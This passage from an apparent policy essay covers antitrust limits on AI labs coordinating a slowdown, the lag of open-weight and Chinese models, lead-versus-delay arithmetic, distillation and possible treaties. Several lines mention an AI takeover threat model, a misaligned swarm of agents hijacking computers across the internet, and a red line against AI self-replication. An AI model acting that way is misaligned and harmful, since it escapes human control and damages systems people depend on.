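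A waiver that stopped such suits would therefore have to come from Congress, which has shown little enthusiasm for one. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators tried to attach a waiver to military legislation. But Republican Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would exempt "the most powerful companies in the history of the world".

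The administration has also been skeptical. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. If so, they asked for considerably more than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

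The dispute has also reached the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby. Contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considered whether the law should treat an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection. The Chamber offered them one possible answer, that no exemption is needed because existing law can already recognise genuine, narrow cooperation. It also raised the possibility of clearer guidance from regulators, which Felstead recommends as a start. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2024 and have opened an inquiry into new ones.

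### Is it a cartel?

A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to limit competition, usually so that they can charge more. Critics of the laboratories suspect that a pacing agreement would be a cartel, regardless of what its members believed. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse", but they also propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership.

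Common rules could favor incumbents. If meeting a standard costs $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion spends a thousandth of it, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million spends half. A common limit on the pace of AI development would also keep the leader ahead for as long as it lasted. The big laboratories could benefit in both ways without intending to, so the objection applies even if they are sincere.

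Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but should not set the pace. He argues that Amodei supports regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring every company to adopt tests Anthropic already runs, and that Anthropic will revise its proposals when they get in its way. Karpf would prefer the government to use the powers it already has. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, who says the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause.

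Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. If the laboratories or their investors pay them well, they depend on the people they are checking. If they earn a fifth of what the employees beside them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at the laboratory. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He thinks the small size of the AI safety field adds to the problem. Many people in it know each other, which makes it easier for laboratories to agree but harder to find an outsider to check them.

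Supporters of coordination can fairly reply that a few executives, under competitive pressure, already set the pace for everyone, and that the public has no more say in this race than it would in a pact. Ordinary antitrust cases concern customers who pay too much, whereas an AI catastrophe would also hurt billions of people who have never bought a subscription. This reply works better against the claim that the race should continue than against Karpf, who wants elected governments to decide.

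### Talks with officials in the room

Government supervision would meet some of the critics' objections. Felstead opposes a general exemption and wants a narrow mechanism, with conditions that stop companies from using safety as a cover for ordinary collusion. Officials could chair the meetings, keep a record, publish the results, and forbid talk of prices or customers. They could also invite smaller developers and let the permission expire unless it was renewed.

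One precedent is the Defense Production Act, which gives companies an antitrust defence for some government-sponsored agreements. During the covid-19 pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to let competing companies plan together how to supply masks and other medical equipment, with officials overseeing the meetings. But those companies were trying to produce more, and no one has used the procedure to slow a whole field of research.

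The laboratories could also deal with the government separately. If the National Security Agency asks each of them to stop a line of cryptography research, as news organisations reported, and each decides to comply, they have not agreed with one another. But if a chief executive phoned a friend at a rival to check that both would comply, the call could turn two lawful decisions into evidence of a conspiracy. The law therefore discourages the leaders from using their personal ties when these would be most useful, because each needs to know what the other will do.

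Supervision works only if officials want a slowdown, and the administration's talk of "moat-digging" suggests many do not. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring every frontier developer to stop at specified thresholds, because companies obeying it would not be conspiring. He considers this the option least likely to happen soon.

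## Laboratories and governments outside the circle

A private understanding among Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk would not bind Moonshot in Beijing or Alibaba in Hangzhou, and neither would a law that made every American developer stop at the same threshold. How much either could achieve depends on how soon others can build what the companies it covers hold back.

### How far behind are the others?

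The latest measurement of how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private, dates from 3 December 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the Progress Index, a scale that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. The first closed model to score at least that high, Claude Fable 5.1, had done so 93 days earlier. By December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

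Most other measurements show a longer lag for Chinese developers. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into its own index. The American and British governments ran the tests in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

| Measure | Period | Models compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Index | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 3 months |
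| Epoch's index | Average since January 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months |
| Epoch's index | Average since 2023 | Best Chinese and best American models | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| British hacking tests | Mid-2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models | 4 to 7 months |
| American government benchmarks | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | 8 months |

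*How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The private tests are probably more trustworthy, because developers can prepare for questions they have seen.

The gap also depends on the ability being tested. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short hacking exercises and some longer simulated attacks. On the exercises, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, trailed by 95 days on the Progress Index when its weights were released, but it was much weaker at hacking than that gap suggests. It scored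 32.2 per cent in a British and American test, against an average of 76.2 per cent for top American models, according to Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

All these figures compare models that the public can use. Anthropic and OpenAI have much stronger models internally, so their real lead may be longer. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too.

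### How much delay can a lead buy?

Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. Bauschard (2026) quotes his reasons in *The Race to What?*. Amodei thinks projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would take the alignment risks that American companies avoid. Even if nothing went wrong, he expects China could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America slowed down.

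The rule follows from simple arithmetic if the follower keeps up its speed. Let L be the lead, in months of progress at the leader's full speed. The leader slows to a fraction s of that speed, and the follower moves at a fraction r. The follower draws level after L/(r − s) months, and by then the leader has delayed its own progress by

D = L(1 − s)/(r − s).

If r is 1, D equals L, however sharply the leader slows. A three-month lead allows a three-month delay, whether the leader stops completely for three months or works at half speed for six. Even the longest lead among the table's recent estimates would allow a delay of only eight months, less than the year or two Amodei hoped for.

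But a slower follower changes the result. If the follower works at three-quarters of the leader's full speed (r = 0.75) and the leader slows to half speed (s = 0.5), a three-month lead lasts a year and gives the leader six extra months. If r is no higher than s, the follower never catches up. The rule therefore depends on how fast Chinese laboratories could advance if the leaders slowed down.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Chinese laboratories would be much slower than American ones, because the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would make its research 1.9 times as fast if the two had equally capable models. The ratio of Chinese to American research speed (r) would then be about 0.53, so the American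 laboratory could work at 55 per cent of full speed indefinitely and stay ahead. Parrack would cap the computing power used for research and let companies keep selling AI.

If Chinese laboratories really worked at about half speed, though, they would be falling nearly six months further behind every year, and they are not. Either they use their computers better than Parrack assumes, or they keep up by learning from what the leaders have already done. In the second case, they would slow down as they drew level. Parrack also considers that China might pool its computers in one project while American companies keep theirs separate, which would raise r.

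Bauschard accepts that America cannot simply stop, but questions what China would lead in. Drones need factories, minerals and engineers as well as a good model, and a lead of a few weeks may disappear with the next release. This is a good reply if progress stays gradual, but a weaker one if the first country to achieve recursive self-improvement pulls permanently ahead, which is the situation Amodei fears most. Bauschard also warns that China might attack American interests, or Taiwan, if it saw an overwhelming American lead coming. If so, a longer lead would allow more time for safety research but also make war more likely.

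### Do the followers depend on copying?

Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reports that in July 2026 Anthropic told an American audience that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, and called for tighter export controls. If Anthropic is right, a slowdown by the leaders would also slow the followers, who would have less to copy. *America First*, an essay on Substack, suggests that an agreement among American laboratories might then work nearly as well as a global one, and much sooner. The essay calls this speculation, and proposes measuring how much each foreign release depends on the public abilities of American models.

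The autumn of 2026 provided a rough test of whether Chinese developers could manage without distillation. After Kimi K3 in July, Chinese companies released no flagship model for more than two months. Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation, and many people took the lull as proof that Chinese developers depended on it. Then Moonshot released K3.1 Pro. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a commentary on the Chinese site Ifeng, called it the plainest counterexample to the claim that Chinese models rely entirely on distillation. Moonshot attributes K3's improvement over its predecessor mainly to its own changes in model design.

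Raschka's figures partly support 佘. K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, so Moonshot narrowed the gap while copying was supposedly getting harder. But Moonshot has an obvious interest in denying that it copies, and it could have collected outputs from American models before the defences improved. Distillation is also only one way to learn from a leader. A company that knows a method has worked elsewhere can skip many failed experiments, even if it never queries the rival's model.

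If copying does matter, the easiest way for American laboratories to hold the followers back would be to not release their best models, which wouldn't slow their own research. That would preserve their lead, but they could still race one another in private, and Chinese spies could still steal the unreleased models. Parrack doubts that the laboratories are on course to protect themselves against a foreign state, and calls their lead "functionally illusory" if China can copy or steal it overnight. America would still have more computers after a theft, so it could pull ahead again, but it would have lost whatever time it had planned to spend on safety.

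### Ties that reach Chinese laboratories

Amodei's first job in AI, in 2014, was at the Silicon Valley laboratory of the Chinese company Baidu, where he helped colleagues in California and Beijing write a paper on recognising English and Mandarin speech. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and wrote influential papers on language models with researchers at Google. In 2025 Tencent hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI and made him its chief AI scientist.

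DeepSeek has fewer such connections. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied in Hangzhou. A 2025 study by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of the company's researchers had never left China to study or work. The Information reported that year that DeepSeek had restricted travel by some of its staff, which would make it harder for them to form ties abroad.

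Chinese and Western scientists also meet to discuss AI's dangers. At an International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Two months later Zhipu, the Chinese developer of GLM, joined Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies in publicly promising not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold that each company sets for itself.

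Ties to Chinese laboratories are weaker than those among the four Western leaders. No known friendship or private investment connects any of the four to the head of a Chinese laboratory. Amodei can telephone Hassabis, who co-founded a rival laboratory, whereas a professor who attends a dialogue can explain the danger to a Chinese company but cannot commit it to anything. Even a personal connection may not be enough. In 1939 Szilard's group reached Joliot through a close friend of his colleague Halban, but Joliot refused to withhold publication.

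Anthropic's stance may be making matters worse. A second researcher named Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025, and wrote that the company's hostile statements about China were a large part of the reason. A Chinese chief executive whom Amodei has accused of copying, and whose chip supply he wants to cut off, has little reason to trust him, even if Amodei sincerely believes that export controls protect the world. The Chinese government also might not let a laboratory keep a private promise to foreigners.

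### Opponents and outsiders in America

Some of the companies outside the circle are American. Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown in September, and his long acquaintance with Hassabis and Altman has not changed his mind. Huamani reported that some technology leaders bristled at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. Nvidia's Jensen Huang benefits from having many developers to sell chips to, including those who build on open-weight models.

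Amazon owns shares in Anthropic, a cautious company, but has not been equally cautious itself. On 1 December it published Ergo's weights, so anyone can now run a model about six months behind Anthropic's best. Founders of new companies are also outsiders, but they often come from the circle. Altman knows Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati well and could easily reach them. But Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence announced in 2024 that it would sell nothing until it had built superintelligence, so rivals could not judge its speed from its products.

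According to Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026), President Trump answered the leaders' call for slower development with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Kamala Harris, his 2024 opponent, wanted federal oversight and international agreements. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Trump seems to object more to slowing down than to safety checks, since he signed the voluntary Accord two weeks later.

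David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. The challenge has merit, because both companies had already paused some work that summer and could have gone further if they truly feared disaster. But refusing it doesn't prove that they were insincere, since a laboratory that wants everyone to slow down may still lose by doing so alone.

Sacks's challenge also fits badly with Trump's slogan. If America must win no matter what, its two strongest laboratories would harm the country by accepting the challenge. Sacks presumably expected them to refuse. Altman came closest to answering both men when he wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", though he added that progress would remain rapid.

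### Buying time and setting terms

A circle of laboratory leaders can give the rest of the world time to prepare, even if it cannot stop everyone. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as a window in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos from the public was useful in this way, even if somebody else would build a similar model within months.

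The window may be too short for defenders to prepare for the worst dangers. In September Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a misaligned swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. If followers trail by three months, they could build such a swarm nine to 15 months after he wrote. American restraint alone would delay the first dangerous swarm only until a less careful developer caught up.

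The leaders might achieve more by working out terms that governments could adopt. In early September OpenAI's Chris Lehane promised to support internationally compatible ways to measure capability and decide when development should slow or stop. Personal ties could help, because a few people who know the technology can compare methods more easily than delegations can. The terms would still have to suit countries that had no part in drafting them. The Toda Peace Institute argues that a coalition of democracies is only a beginning. It wants a United Nations process on verification in which the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks help set the standards.

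In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) works through what a treaty between China and the NATO countries might contain. It would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Progress would slow but not stop, because developers could still improve their data and methods. The cap would last for a fixed period, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for safely raising it. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the time it took to build the most quickly built frontier data centre so far. The notice would give the other members time to respond if, say, a country outside the treaty began building one.

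Finke assumes that America leads by about seven months. With a larger lead, America could insist on conditions that closely track the real danger, even if they were hard to check. If the lead is nearer three months, simple limits that each side can verify become more attractive. Finke also assumes that the main deterrent to cheating on the treaty would be damage to a country's reputation, which is a weak deterrent for a country that expects to win permanently.

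So far, governments have agreed on much less. When Trump hosted a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House announced steps towards a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. Amodei welcomed it in his November essay, while still supporting export controls. A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a conflict, though it would not limit anyone's research. If a swarm of American agents broke into Chinese computers, for instance, officials in Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack unless American officials told them otherwise.

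The hotline could also help with a larger agreement. Amodei told ChinaTalk that both countries would rationally keep pushing the technology forward "absent very strong evidence of danger". Incident reports could supply that evidence to people with the authority to act on it. The Western laboratory leaders could help by telling their own government promptly and frankly when something goes wrong. Washington would then decide whether to tell China, and Chinese laboratories would have to be equally frank with Beijing.
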